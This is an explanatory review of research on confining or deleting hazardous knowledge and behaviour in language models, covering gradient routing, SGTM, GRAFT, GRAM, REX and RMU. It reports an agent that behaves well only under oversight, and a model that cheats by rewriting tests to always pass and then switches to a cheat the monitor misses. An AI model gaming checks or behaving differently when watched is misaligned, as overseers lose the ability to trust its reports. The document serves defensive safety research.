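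They expressed each result as a loss of training computation. A figure of 7 per cent means that an ordinary model could reach the same quality on that subject with 7 per cent less training. A good result is a high figure for biology and low figures for the other subjects.

| Subject | Weak filter | Strict filter | SGTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
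| General knowledge | −10% | −15% | 5% |

The filtered models gained general knowledge because they spent the same number of training steps on the remaining text. SGTM slowed general learning by 5 per cent (6 elsewhere in the paper), but it removed more biology than the strict filter and kept much more of the neighbouring sciences. It also removed more biology than either filter at any given level of general knowledge. Repeating the experiment with military topics gave similar results.

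A developer might still reasonably choose the weak filter, which removed nearly as much biology knowledge and did less damage to the model's other knowledge. Shilov and colleagues concede that filtering could be practical in this setting. They argue for SGTM because much larger models may learn a dangerous subject from the few texts that a filter misses.

In the recovery test, each model was fine-tuned on equal parts biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as an unfiltered model. The RMU model needed 50 steps, or 13 million tokens of biology. The weakly filtered model needed 325 steps, and the SGTM and strictly filtered models each needed 350, or 92 million tokens of biology. By this measure, the reserved weights had held nearly all the biology the model learned.

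SGTM's slightly worse general ability accounts for part of this. When the researchers compared it with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at a similar level of general knowledge, it recovered biology in about as many steps as the weakly filtered one. It also recovered faster at the start, which suggests that some knowledge was only suppressed. The test used ordinary fine-tuning, without the rescaling of attention weights that weakened the filtered *Deep Ignorance* models. The models were also too small to score meaningfully on tests of dangerous knowledge such as WMDP, so all of these results concern how well a model predicts text. Shilov and colleagues expect an SGTM model to be as vulnerable as a filtered one if someone supplies the missing knowledge in the prompt.

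A single training run could in principle produce the complete model for trusted users and the reduced one for everyone else. But with the settings that removed biology best, the complete model was only as good at biology as an ordinary model with 85 per cent less training. Reserving more neurons and relaxing the masks cut this shortfall to 30 per cent. Deletion then raised it to 88 per cent, a somewhat worse result than filtering achieved. GRAM, a later design, is intended to produce modules that work well when switched on and leave little behind when switched off.

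### Restricting behaviour instead of knowledge

Cloud and colleagues also used gradient routing to remove an inclination. They trained an agent to move around a five-by-five grid containing two targets, Diamond and Ghost. They wanted it to go to Diamond and avoid Ghost, but the training program could detect which target it had reached only when that target was under oversight. The agent could observe which targets were under oversight, so it could learn to behave well only when doing so affected its reward.

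When the program penalised the agent for reaching Ghost every time it could detect this, the agent learned to avoid Ghost under oversight and to walk to it otherwise if it was closer than Diamond. Training only on episodes with a known outcome didn't work either when oversight was below 40 per cent.

For gradient routing, the researchers built the agent with a Diamond expert, a Ghost expert and a gate that mixed their outputs. They rewarded the agent equally for reaching either target. When the program could identify the target, only the matching expert learned from the episode, and the gate learned to favour that expert. In other episodes, the whole network learned normally. After training, the researchers fixed the gate so that only the Diamond expert acted.

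The resulting agent headed for Diamond even when neither target was under oversight. With 5 per cent oversight, it did about as well as agents trained by the other methods with 30 per cent. It still walked onto Ghost when Ghost lay on the shortest path to Diamond.

This limit differs from removing virology because the agent keeps the skill it needs to walk to Ghost, which is the same skill it uses to walk to Diamond. Someone with the weights could probably easily retrain it to seek Ghost. The method is therefore more useful against unwanted behaviour that arises during training than against someone who steals the weights.

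Cloud and colleagues expect a dangerous skill to be hard to confine when it overlaps with a useful one, as hacking does with cybersecurity research. They think the inclination to hack may be easier to confine, but once the part that holds it is deleted, the rest of the model has to act in situations which that part used to handle. The developer can't simply repair the model with more training, as was done in the virology experiment, because that training could bring the inclination back.

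Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, applied gradient routing to reward hacking in language models. Their method, GRAFT, adds two sets of new neurons to a finished model, one to keep and one to delete. A monitor reads each attempt at a task. If it detects cheating, GRAFT updates only the removable neurons. Otherwise it updates both sets. The monitor doesn't change the reward, so the model earns no extra reward by hiding its cheating from the monitor. GRAFT also trains the neurons it will keep on their own, using separate tasks where cheating is impossible.

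In the main experiment, the eight-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B solved arithmetic puzzles and returned each solution with a program that tested it. The model could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, which the monitor detected, or by removing a rule from the test, which the monitor missed. When the researchers penalised detected cheating, the model switched to removing the rule in about 26 per cent of its attempts, and a developer who relied on the monitor would have seen no cheating. With GRAFT, the model replaced the test in up to 38 per cent of attempts while it still had its removable neurons. Deleting those neurons reduced cheating of every kind to nearly zero, and the share of puzzles the model solved was still about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

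The kinds of cheating that the monitor missed never became common during the GRAFT runs, probably because the detectable kind still earned full reward. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of leaving the reward alone more clearly than it shows absorption. Six smaller environments tested absorption more directly. In one, a model with 135 million parameters earned extra reward for adding words such as "actually" or "indeed" to its answers, and the monitor missed only "indeed". Detecting some forms of cheating was enough for GRAFT to suppress the others. But to keep performance up, the researchers had to penalise detected cheating by the version of the model that would remain after deletion, so the monitor did affect the reward there.

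A variant of gradient routing for ordinary fine-tuning worked on Qwen3-32B, which was trained on recorded coding sessions that included cheating. The final model never cheated, even when prompts encouraged it to, and it solved as many problems as a model trained on perfectly filtered sessions.

### Selective modularity

These experiments are part of a wider research agenda called *selective modularity*, which aims to give a network internal structure only where safety depends on it and to leave the rest to ordinary training. Cloud and colleagues give the example of a factory-planning system with extensive knowledge of economics that meets its targets by manipulating market prices. Removing knowledge the job doesn't require, in line with least privilege, would rule out such strategies, and a recovery test could check that the knowledge was gone.

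Proponents also imagine a physics assistant that knows little about human society, cybersecurity or its own situation as an AI system. Filtering is unlikely to produce one, because almost all text contains information about people. They hope that a developer could route a few central concepts and that absorption would bring the rest into the same parameters. Nobody has shown this for knowledge so widespread. The California experiment is only loosely similar, and the virology experiment covered a subject with a distinctive vocabulary. A capable model might also work out the missing facts from its prompt. Proponents reply that having to do so would make the model worse at harmful work and force it to reason in a form that people can monitor more easily.

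To help with oversight, Cloud and colleagues suggest using strong activity in a module to warn an operator that the model is using a particular capability, but they did not build such an alarm. Proponents would also like to confine dishonesty and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in the way that GRAFT confined reward hacking. Examples of these are harder to find for routing, because a dishonest answer about medicine also contains a lot of ordinary medical information that the developer would want to keep.

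## GRAM: one model with modules that can be switched off

*Gradient-routed auxiliary modules* (GRAM) are an attempt to use one training run to get both a clean deletion and a complete model that is good at the restricted subject. SGTM could not provide both at the same settings. Roland and colleagues at AE Studio, a software company that also does AI safety research, developed the method with Anthropic and published it in July 2026. They wanted a single model that an operator could configure in many ways, with each configuration about as good as a separate model trained on filtered data.

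### How the modules learn

GRAM adds small groups of neurons to the feed-forward layer of every transformer block, one group for each restricted subject. The virology groups in all the blocks together form the virology module, and the rest of the model is the *core*. For an input x, the output of a feed-forward layer is

h(x) = core(x) + Σᵢ tᵢ · auxᵢ(x)

where auxᵢ(x) is the contribution of module i. The operator sets tᵢ to 1 to switch a module on and to 0 to switch it off.

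The developer sorts the training text into batches (groups of texts that the model processes together) and labels each one as general text or as one of the restricted subjects. The core learns from every general batch. On a batch from a restricted subject, such as virology, the core and that subject's module make predictions together. The module always learns from the errors, but the core learns from them only some of the time.

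The *auxiliary spread* is the probability that the core also learns from a restricted batch. A low value keeps the restricted subject out of the core, but it also prevents the core from learning anything in those texts that would be useful outside that subject. In the main experiment on real data, the value was 0.5, so the core learned from about half of the virology batches. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, written for general readers, simplifies this by describing the core as frozen whenever the model trains on virology.

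*Core robustness* is the probability that a random module is switched on during a general batch. Switching modules on at random trains the core to work well whichever modules the operator later chooses. The *auxiliary factor* strengthens the training of a subject's module, and the developer can set it separately for each subject. Raising it makes the model better at that subject while the module is on.

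Four modules that can each be on or off give 16 capability profiles, and 20 modules would give more than a million. To select a profile, an operator only has to change the values of tᵢ, which can also lie between 0 and 1. When Roland and colleagues gradually turned a module up, the model's skill in that subject rose steadily and its performance on general text stayed the same.

### The compute ratio

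Roland and colleagues express nearly all their results as a *compute ratio*, which converts a model's loss into an amount of training. The reference is a baseline, an ordinary model of the same size trained on all the data:

compute ratio = (steps the baseline needed to reach the model's loss) / (steps in the baseline's whole training)

Suppose the baseline trains for 10,000 steps. The researchers switch off a GRAM model's virology module and measure the model's loss on virology papers. If the baseline had the same loss after 6,100 steps, the ratio is 0.61, which means that the GRAM model without the module predicts virology papers as well as the baseline did 61 per cent of the way through its training.

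To find the right step, the researchers record the baseline's loss about 100 times during training and fit a curve to the measurements:

L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α)

Here s is the number of steps, and A, s₀ and α are fitted constants. The curve flattens as training goes on, so a small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in the amount of training. If α were 0.1 and s₀ were 0, a baseline that finished with a loss of 2.50 would have had a loss of about 2.63 when it was 61 per cent of the way through training. A model can score above 1 because the curve continues past the end of the baseline's training.

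Much of what helps a model predict a virology paper is ordinary English and general science, so even a model that has never seen such a paper scores well above zero. A ratio of 0.61 therefore does not mean that the model has kept 61 per cent of the facts. The ratio of a filtered model shows how low we can reasonably expect the figure to go.

### Children's stories

The first experiment used about two million short stories generated by a language model, each labeled with one of 48 topics. Roland and colleagues restricted four topics: deadlines, alien encounters, bygone eras and cultural traditions. They trained one GRAM model with 26 million parameters and compared it with five models trained on filtered data. One of the five was trained on only the 44 unrestricted topics, and the rest were each trained on those 44 plus one restricted topic.

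With every module off, the GRAM model had a ratio of 0.69 on alien stories, the same as the filtered model trained without them. With the alien module on, the ratio was 0.99, also the same as the corresponding filtered model. Removing stories about bygone eras made much less difference. The ratio on those stories was still 0.90 with both methods, presumably because a model can learn most of what it needs to predict them from the other stories.

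The samples fit these figures. One prompt described a boy who wakes before dawn to a strange whirring outside. The model wrote that he saw a small glowing alien when the alien module was on, and tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

In the recovery test, the researchers fine-tuned each model for 75 steps on 128 passages from each removed topic. GRAM's average ratio on removed topics rose from 0.77 to 0.86, and filtering's rose from 0.78 to 0.87. They also tested MaxEnt, a form of post-hoc unlearning that trains a finished model to spread its predictions as evenly as possible over all tokens when given unwanted text. MaxEnt's ratio rose from 0.84 to 0.98, almost back to the baseline.

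In the story models, raising the auxiliary spread from 0 to 1 improved the score on retained topics from 0.88 to 1.04, but it also raised the score on removed topics from 0.69 to 0.89. With core robustness at 0, the core scored 0.98 on general stories when it ran alone and only 0.87 with a module attached. At moderate values, it scored about 0.93 either way. At 1, the core depended on the modules, and its score fell to 0.79 without them.

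General performance stayed roughly constant at 0.88 when the number of modules increased from 4 to 20. Removal became somewhat less effective, which the researchers expected because they had split the same amount of restricted text among more topics.

### Four subjects from real data

The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters and four restricted subjects: virology, nuclear physics, cybersecurity and Lisp. Lisp, a programming language, stood in for specialised coding work, such as changes to a company's internal software. Each subject had 40 million tokens, about 0.25 per cent of the training data. The general text, about 16 billion tokens, came from educational web pages, code in other languages and scientific papers on other subjects. The researchers included those papers so that the core would learn what a scientific paper looks like, and the modules would differ only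 in subject matter.

Each module had 49.2 million parameters, so the four together made the model about a quarter larger. The active modules added some computation, so the researchers used slightly less training text to keep the total computation equal to the baseline's.

The table gives Roland and colleagues' compute ratios, averaged over five profiles (the core alone and the core with each single module). LoRA branches are an alternative design that trains a core on general text and then adds one adapter per subject.

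| Method | General text | Subjects kept | Subjects removed | Removed subjects after recovery test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering (five models) | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| GRAM (one model) | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| LoRA branches (one model) | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| MaxEnt (five models) | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

GRAM removed subjects about as well as filtering, with a fifth of the training compute. It did better than filtering on the subjects the researchers kept, probably because a GRAM model trains on all four subjects and what it learns from one helps with another. MaxEnt had the lowest ratio on removed subjects until fine-tuning reversed most of the effect. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) similarly found that most of the methods they tested for making models forget cybersecurity appeared to hide the knowledge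 rather than remove it.

GRAM did slightly worse than filtering in the recovery test. Its ratio rose by 0.09, compared with 0.05 for filtering, and the gap between the two final figures is larger than the variation between training runs. A likely reason is that the GRAM core had learned from half of the restricted batches, whereas a filtered model was trained on none of the removed text.

The simulated attacker was also weak. The researchers fine-tuned on about half a million tokens per subject, 1.3 per cent of what the model was originally trained on, and went over them up to 200 times. The attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models used about 300 million tokens. The test also did not include the rescaling of attention weights that made those models easier to retrain.

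The averages hide large differences between subjects. With only the virology module on, the GRAM model's ratio was 0.07 on Lisp, 0.65 on nuclear physics and 0.76 on cybersecurity. Lisp looks unlike most other code, and the model could hardly predict it without the Lisp module. The cybersecurity texts were papers on operating systems, networks, security and cryptography, and the model can evidently learn much of their content from general code and web pages. LoRA branches produced the same pattern, with ratios of 0.10, 0.60 and 0.72. Even when a module works as designed, switching it off can leave the model most of the way to the baseline on a subject like cybersecurity.

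Switching off a module removed fairly specialised knowledge. In sample sentences, switching off the nuclear module raised the loss mainly on terms such as "fission" and "scission" and hardly at all on ordinary words. The researchers chose those sentences as illustrations, so they are weaker evidence than the averages.

### The case for LoRA branches

To make LoRA branches, the researchers trained a core on general text alone and froze it. They then trained a separate LoRA adapter for each restricted subject, mixing in general text. The adapters had as many parameters as GRAM's modules, and the total computation was the same.

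This simpler method matched GRAM on real data and did slightly better in the recovery test. Another advantage is that deleting the adapter leaves a core that has never trained on the restricted texts, provided the labels are right. In an earlier conference abstract, Roland and colleagues called GRAM "gradient-routed mixture-of-experts" and claimed that it preserved capabilities better than LoRA. The final results support this claim for the children's stories, where GRAM scored 0.94 on general topics and LoRA 0.84, but not for the main experiment.

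In models with 100 million parameters, the researchers built GRAM with adapters instead of neurons, and LoRA branches with neurons instead of adapters. Each training procedure gave much the same results with either type of module. The important choice is therefore whether to teach the restricted subjects throughout training, as in GRAM, or add them at the end, as with LoRA branches. The researchers think their experiment favoured adding them at the end, because the restricted dataset was small and the model saw it only once. GRAM might do better with more restricted data.

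GRAM lost less performance than LoRA adapters did when several modules were combined. With all four modules on, its ratio on virology fell from 0.99 (with the virology module alone) to 0.95, and its ratio on general text fell from 0.96 to 0.90. When the researchers added four LoRA adapters together, virology fell from 0.95 to 0.78 and general text from 0.95 to 0.76. GRAM's result is surprising because the model never ran with more than one module during training, and Roland and colleagues do not have a clear explanation for it.

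A single run would not provide 16 usable profiles without this property. But the main comparisons cover only six of them: the core alone, the core with each of the four modules, and the core with all four together. A developer using LoRA could also train one adapter for each combination of subjects, which would be manageable with four subjects but impractical with 20.

GRAM also had an advantage when labels were missing. The researchers trained models with 400 million parameters after removing the labels from half of the training data. With filtering and LoRA branches, they treated unlabelled text as general text, so the core learned any restricted material in it. With GRAM, they switched on every module for unlabelled batches and let the whole model learn. After they switched the modules off, GRAM's ratio on restricted subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both alternatives. The researchers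 attribute the lower ratio to absorption, the explanation given for similar results in the earlier studies of gradient routing.

Fine-tuning on a small sample then cut GRAM's lead over filtering by nearly two thirds. GRAM's ratio rose to 0.76, while filtering's stayed at 0.85. Some of the knowledge probably remained in the core in a form that a little retraining could recover.

Losing half the labels at random is also unusual. The *Deep Ignorance* keyword list missed very few relevant documents, and a real classifier's mistakes would cluster in texts that are hard to classify. Roland and colleagues list clustered errors as a subject for future research.

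### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

To see whether the results depend on size, Roland and colleagues trained models at seven sizes. They gave each model about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for dividing a computing budget between model size and data, and kept the restricted text at 1 per cent of the general text. They trained the filtered models in this comparison on general text and virology, and kept only the virology module or adapter in the others. The ratios below are for the three removed subjects.

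| Parameters | Filtering | GRAM | LoRA branches | Filtering, after recovery test | GRAM, after recovery test | LoRA, after recovery test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 1.05 | 1.09 | 1.02 |
| 400 million | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 2 billion | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 5 billion | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.44 |

Removal set the larger models back by a greater share of the baseline's training, and the three methods gave similar results. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model learns mostly general language, which it can pick up from any text, while a larger one also learns details that appear only in specialist papers. Missing those papers would therefore set the larger model back more.

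The figures after the recovery test improve with model size partly because the test gets easier to pass. The fine-tuning sample stayed at about half a million tokens while the training data grew, so it fell from roughly a fifth of the original text on each subject for the smallest models to about 0.2 per cent for the largest. An attacker with a fixed collection of papers would face the same difficulty, but an attacker who could collect more text for a larger model might do better than the table suggests.

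These ratios are all relative to a baseline of the same size. Roland and colleagues point out that, in absolute terms, the larger models are still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. The absolute level matters more for assessing misuse risk, because a very capable model with a ratio of 0.42 could still have more dangerous knowledge than a small model that had lost nothing.

The two largest sizes had one training run per method, and the others had three. The five-billion-parameter GRAM model had an anomalous score of 1.51 on virology with the module on, as though the baseline had trained for 50 per cent longer. The researchers trace this to a change in how they added up gradients. A training program usually splits a large batch into pieces and combines their gradients before it updates the weights. In the smaller GRAM runs, all the pieces combined in one update had to follow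 the same routing rule. This weakened the modules, so the researchers raised the auxiliary factor to compensate. At five billion parameters, they switched to a method that can mix different kinds of text in one update but left the auxiliary factor high.

A test at 200 million parameters supports this explanation. Switching to the mixed method raised the ratio on the kept subject from 0.75 to 1.11 and barely changed the ratio on removed subjects. The anomaly is therefore weak evidence against GRAM's ability to remove a subject. However, the largest run differs from the others in procedure as well as size, so the trend up to five billion parameters is less certain than it would be if all seven runs had used the same procedure.

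Matching the results of filtering may also be too modest a goal. Glarou and Jaggi suppressed medical knowledge during training and found that the trade-off between resistance to fine-tuning and performance on other text improved as models grew.

### Hosted and released models

A developer that runs a GRAM model on its own servers could leave the modules off for most users. A jailbreak, which gets a model to use knowledge it would otherwise withhold, could not switch on modules that take no part in the computation. This would not protect against someone who stole the complete weights, which include the modules.

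The developer of an open-weight model would delete the restricted modules before release and could keep the full model for trusted users. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes having both versions available as an advantage of localising knowledge over filtering it out of the pretraining data.

The idea soon came up in the policy debate about open-weight models. In a statement of 27 July 2026, Anthropic said it was not advocating a ban on open-weight models as a category, and called for safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. A press release from AE Studio (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, referring to the modular training research as one of the methods that may make open models safer.

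In the same release, AE Studio's chief executive, Judd Rosenblatt, says that the model "behaved as if it never learned that information", even after simulated attacks. The average results are close to this, but the attackers had only half a million tokens per subject, and the 800-million-parameter GRAM model recovered more than the filtered models did. Anthropic is more cautious. GRAM has not been used in any of its production models, and the company is "not sure it ever will be".

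### Overlapping subjects and later training

GRAM's hardest problem, which filtering shares, is that some dangerous capabilities may overlap so much with useful ones that no method can separate them. For example, if the developer labels only the most specialised papers as virology, the core keeps most of the relevant background, but with a broader label, ordinary users lose much of the model's knowledge of biology.

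Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, draw a different conclusion from the same overlap. They argue that hazardous and harmless knowledge share vocabulary, concepts and causal structure, and that attempts to suppress one tend to damage the other. Their method puts a special token beside hazardous sentences during further training, then teaches the model to answer hazardous questions only when that token is present. In models of up to 14 billion parameters, accuracy on hazardous questions stayed near 18 per cent without the token, and the models kept 93 per cent of their score on a general knowledge test. But the method limits only what the model expresses. The knowledge stays in the weights, and someone who could retrain the model might be able to recover it.

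Roland and colleagues measured only how well their models predict text. Loss usually tracks performance on practical tasks, but it averages over every token in a paper. A model could have a much higher loss on technical terms and still give useful help with a laboratory procedure, or predict the papers quite well and be no help at all. They did not test whether a model could plan an experiment or find a flaw in a program. Most of the restricted papers were also ordinary research.

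The models also did not go through instruction tuning (fine-tuning on examples of requests and good answers) or reinforcement learning, which developers normally use after the original training to turn a text predictor into an assistant. Roland and colleagues do not know whether these stages would strengthen or weaken the separation. The conversations used in these stages could contain some virology, and the core could learn from it unless the developer routes those updates too.

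GRAFT, which Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) applied to reward hacking in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, is evidence that gradient routing can work during reinforcement learning. But its removable part held a habit of cheating, and the experiments did not test whether a knowledge module from earlier training would stay separate. Hu, Ward and colleagues note that their experiments were also limited to small models and simple monitors.

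GRAM would make a large training run considerably more complex, and Roland and colleagues acknowledge that developers may prefer to avoid this. It also has to be in place from the start of training, because the modules begin with random weights and specialise as the model trains. A developer with a finished model would need another approach, such as the removable experts in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026).

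### When a model can learn the subject again

A reader commenting on a post by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues on the discussion forum LessWrong asked whether GRAM would remain useful once models can learn continually and work out missing knowledge for themselves. Such a model might read virology papers during a task, or derive the important facts from general biology, in which case deleting the module would no longer matter.

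The researchers replied that the objection applies equally to data filtering, which GRAM imitates. They then considered an attacker who gives the model a large amount of virology in its prompt, from which it derives instructions for a weapon. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can monitor the prompt and intervene before the model gives dangerous instructions. The attacker also has to supply the material, perhaps millions of tokens, and pay for the model to process it. In their view, a model without the knowledge is therefore at least as safe as one that has it, and misusing it costs more.

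This is a reasonable defence of GRAM as one safeguard among several. It doesn't help with released weights, because the developer cannot see what people put in the prompt. It also doesn't address continual learning, the harder half of the question. A model that learns continually would change its weights as it worked, and nothing in GRAM keeps new virology knowledge out of the core after training ends. The developer would also have to label and route that later learning, or discard the changes after each task.

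## REX: moving hazardous knowledge out of a model already trained

To remove a subject from a finished model, a developer first has to gather the model's knowledge of it into removable parts. Cheng Jin, Zhongtian Ma and colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory propose a method for this, REX (Relocating into Removable EXperts), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, a preprint from October 2026. REX adds new experts to a finished mixture-of-experts model, trains the model to use them for the hazardous subject, and deletes them before release. No other group appears to have replicated the results yet.

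### Changing the weights in place

The usual way to try to remove hazardous knowledge from a trained model is post-hoc unlearning, with methods such as RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning). *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) introduced RMU and WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), the test that supplied the biology questions for *Deep Ignorance*.

WMDP has 3,668 four-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. To avoid publishing a guide to weapons, the experts who wrote it asked about knowledge that leads up to dangerous knowledge, is closely related to it or forms one component of it. They held back 122 biology questions as too sensitive. A model's scores on the withheld and published questions were similar before and after unlearning, which supports using WMDP as a stand-in for more dangerous knowledge. To check whether unlearning damages other knowledge,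 researchers use MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a four-choice test of academic and professional subjects from law to virology.

RMU acts on the vectors inside the model. When the model reads hazardous text, training pushes the vectors at one chosen layer towards a fixed random direction, u, and makes them much longer. When it reads harmless text, training keeps them close to what they were:

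L = mean over hazardous tokens of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² + α · mean over harmless tokens of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

Here h(t) is the vector for token t in the model under training, h₀(t) is the corresponding vector in the original model, c sets the length, and α sets the weight of the second term. The later layers then receive vectors they cannot use. On Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, RMU cut the biology score from 63.7 to 31.2 per cent and the MMLU score only from 58.1 to 57.1.

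RMU changes only three layers, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it may obscure knowledge more than remove it. An automated jailbreak that worked on an ordinary model in fewer than 50 steps got only gibberish from an RMU model after 2,500. But when they fine-tuned an RMU model on the cybersecurity texts, its score recovered. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) found that even training on unrelated data could restore almost all of the lost performance. Someone who fine-tunes a released model for a harmless purpose could therefore bring the hazardous knowledge back by accident.

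### Copying the right experts

REX begins by measuring which experts the model uses for hazardous text. In each layer, the researchers count how often the router picks expert i on hazardous text and on general text, and take the difference:

Δᵢ = fᵢ(hazardous) − fᵢ(general)

Suppose the router picks one expert for 30 per cent of hazardous tokens and 28 per cent of general ones, and a second expert for 12 per cent and 3 per cent. The first expert has a difference of only 0.02 because it is used for all kinds of text. The second has a difference of 0.09, so it is a better candidate for holding knowledge specific to the hazardous subject.

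REX creates the removable experts by copying the eight experts with the largest differences in each layer, along with the router weights that produce their scores. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, one of the models tested, the copies join 256 existing experts per layer, of which the router selects eight for each token.

REX scales the originals down by a factor of 0.3 to 0.7 because they would otherwise compete with their copies for the same tokens. Setting the originals to zero would severely damage the model's general ability.

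The model then trains on a mixture of hazardous and general text. For Qwen3.5 and biology, this took 164 million hazardous tokens and 109 million general ones, a tiny fraction of what training such a model from scratch requires. The attention layers and other shared parts stay frozen. Hazardous text updates only the new experts and the router, while general text updates only the original experts and the router. On general text, the training program also sets the new experts' scores to minus infinity before the router selects experts, so the original experts learn to work without them.

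SGTM uses similar masks to keep new knowledge out of the protected weights. In REX, the original experts already contain the hazardous knowledge, and masks cannot remove it. Jin and colleagues therefore rely on forgetting. The original experts keep adapting to general text but receive no more training on the hazardous subject, so they gradually get worse at it.

"Relocating" overstates what happened in four of the six runs, including the one on Qwen3.5 and biology. In those runs, the researchers kept the new experts' own weights fixed during this stage, so those experts learned nothing. Training taught the router to send hazardous tokens to these copies and let the original experts' weights change.

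### Training the router

The router needs its own training signal, because deleting the new experts does little if hazardous tokens go elsewhere. REX adds two penalties to the ordinary loss. One depends on z̄, the average share of the selected experts' total weight that goes to the new experts:

- on hazardous text, L_mass = λ_h · max(0, τ_h − z̄)
- on general text, L_mass = λ_s · max(0, z̄ − τ_s)

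For Qwen3.5, the floor τ_h was 0.75 and the ceiling τ_s was 0.02. The coefficients λ_h and λ_s set the strength of each penalty. If the new experts get 60 per cent of the weight on a hazardous batch, the penalty is based on the 15-point shortfall, and if they get 80 per cent, there is no penalty.

Limiting the share does not keep the new experts out of general text altogether, since the router can select an expert and give it very little weight. The other penalty therefore looks at the selection itself. Let s_K be the score of the lowest-ranked original expert that would make the selection, and h_max the highest score among the new experts. On general text,

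L_rank = mean over tokens of max(0, δ − (s_K − h_max))

With δ at 0.1, every new expert has to score at least 0.1 below the cut-off. If the cut-off is 1.50 and the best new expert scores 1.45, the penalty is 0.05.

Before training, the new experts received 17 to 27 per cent of the weight on biology texts, depending on the model. Training raised their share to between 65 and 76 per cent. On cybersecurity, where there was much less text to train on, their share reached only 35 to 47 per cent. On general text, they were meant to receive at most 2 per cent of the weight, but in the worst case they still received 20 per cent.

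### Deletion, cleanup and further training

The researchers next delete the new experts and their router weights, but keep a copy. Some hazardous knowledge remains in the original experts and the frozen parts of the model, so the researchers apply a light round of RMU to the expert weights in a few early layers.

A developer would normally still have to fine-tune the model into an assistant, and this step undoes RMU. REX reattaches the new experts first, then fine-tunes the whole model without masks. The router still sends tokens related to the hazardous subject to the new experts, so most of what the model relearns about it should end up there. The developer then deletes the new experts again and releases the rest, keeping the full model for trusted users.

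Jin and colleagues tested this on the open-weight models Qwen3.5, Intern-S2 and Gemma 4, treating biology and cybersecurity separately. The fine-tuning used 250 million tokens of instructions and answers. The table gives the percentage of WMDP questions answered correctly.

| Model and subject | Original | REX, before fine-tuning | REX, after | RMU, before fine-tuning | RMU, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
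| Qwen3.5, biology | 83.2 | 32.4 | 42.8 | 44.1 | 78.3 |
| Intern-S2, biology | 83.4 | 29.6 | 55.0 | 37.4 | 82.0 |
| Gemma 4, biology | 78.9 | 33.6 | 41.3 | 29.2 | 60.8 |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 57.6 | 28.2 | 27.3 | 27.5 | 40.6 |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 58.9 | 26.3 | 29.8 | 35.7 | 51.2 |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 50.8 | 29.4 | 34.0 | 26.8 | 35.7 |

The researchers compared REX with nine unlearning methods in all, leaving out any that had wrecked the model's general ability. After fine-tuning, REX had the lowest score in all six cases. Its score was at least 19 points below the next lowest on biology, but the gap was as small as 1.5 points on cybersecurity.

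The model loses more of its other knowledge than the headline comparison shows. On Qwen3.5, the whole REX procedure lowered MMLU by 5.2 points, from 82.4 to 77.2 per cent, while RMU by itself did not lower it. The headline comparison measures only the effect of deleting the biology experts, after REX had already changed the model and its MMLU score was 80.1. That deletion lowered WMDP-Bio by 48.4 points and MMLU by 2.9. Most of the overall MMLU loss was in neighbouring subjects. Accuracy on biology and health questions fell from 86.9 to 66.9 per cent, and on everything else from 81.7 to 79.0.

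The full models, which trusted users get, lose less hazardous knowledge. When both were fine-tuned the same way, the full models scored 2.3 to 6.0 points lower on WMDP than the original models.

### What deletion achieves without the cleanup

REX combines a structural change with a conventional unlearning method, so its results depend on both. The researchers also measured them separately. These are the biology scores:

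| Treatment | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New experts deleted, no RMU | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| The same RMU cleanup on the original model | 41.6 | 33.3 | 48.5 |
| New experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| Deleted and cleaned, then fine-tuned without the new experts | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
| Deleted and cleaned, fine-tuned with the new experts, then deleted again | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |

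Deletion alone lowered Qwen3.5's score from 81.8 to 62.9 per cent, a drop of 18.9 points. Intern-S2 dropped 15.1 points and Gemma 4 only 6.0. All three models still answered well over half of the questions correctly. RMU brought the scores close to chance, and it produced most of that reduction even on a model with nothing deleted.

The 48.4-point drop comes from a different comparison. Jin and colleagues reattached the new experts to the cleaned Qwen3.5 model, which raised its score from 32.4 to 80.8 per cent, and concluded that these experts store the hazardous knowledge. But RMU scrambled the vectors in a few early layers and not the new experts, so reattaching the experts may instead have let hazardous tokens bypass the damage and reach whatever knowledge the later layers still hold. The model scored 62.9 per cent with neither the new experts nor the cleanup, which suggests that the later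 layers hold a good deal.

A control experiment shows that the biology score depends on the new experts. On Intern-S2, deleting the new experts lowered the score to 64.3 per cent, while deleting the same number of original experts at random left it at about 79 per cent. The two deletions had the same effect on MMLU. But the router was sending most biology tokens to the new experts by then, so deleting them was bound to hurt biology more. A stricter control would delete the original experts that biology relied on most, without relocating anything first.

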